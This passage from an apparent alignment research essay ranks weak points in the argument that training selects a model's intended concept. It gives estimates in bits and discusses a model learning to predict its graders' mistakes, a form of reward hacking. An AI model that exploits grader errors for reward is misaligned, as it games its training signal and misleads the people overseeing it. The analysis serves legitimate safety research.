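
### Ranking the weak points

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that, because the model has the intended concept, training will select it rather than a closely related one. The ranking below starts from a 50-bit pointer and uses the illustrative figures above, so its order is more reliable than its numbers.

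| Weak point | How much it could change the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. Predictable labelling errors favour a neighbour such as "rated good" | About 11,400 bits per million labels, with no upper limit |
| 2. The concept breaks down in unfamiliar situations | From almost nothing to about 1,400 bits per million situations |
| 3. The choice of language changes which goal is shorter | Possibly hundreds of bits in either direction |
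| 4. The model has to separate wants from mistakes | From under one bit to about 250 bits with a pretrained model, and perhaps far more without one |
| 5. The intended pointer is not of average length | About 40 bits in either direction |

The difference between share of capacity and odds determines how much each bit matters, but it isn't in the table because it doesn't change the number of bits. If Carlsmith's preferred account of training is right, the third and fifth points hardly matter. The first would matter on either account, because a model that predicts its graders' mistakes earns more reward than one that doesn't.
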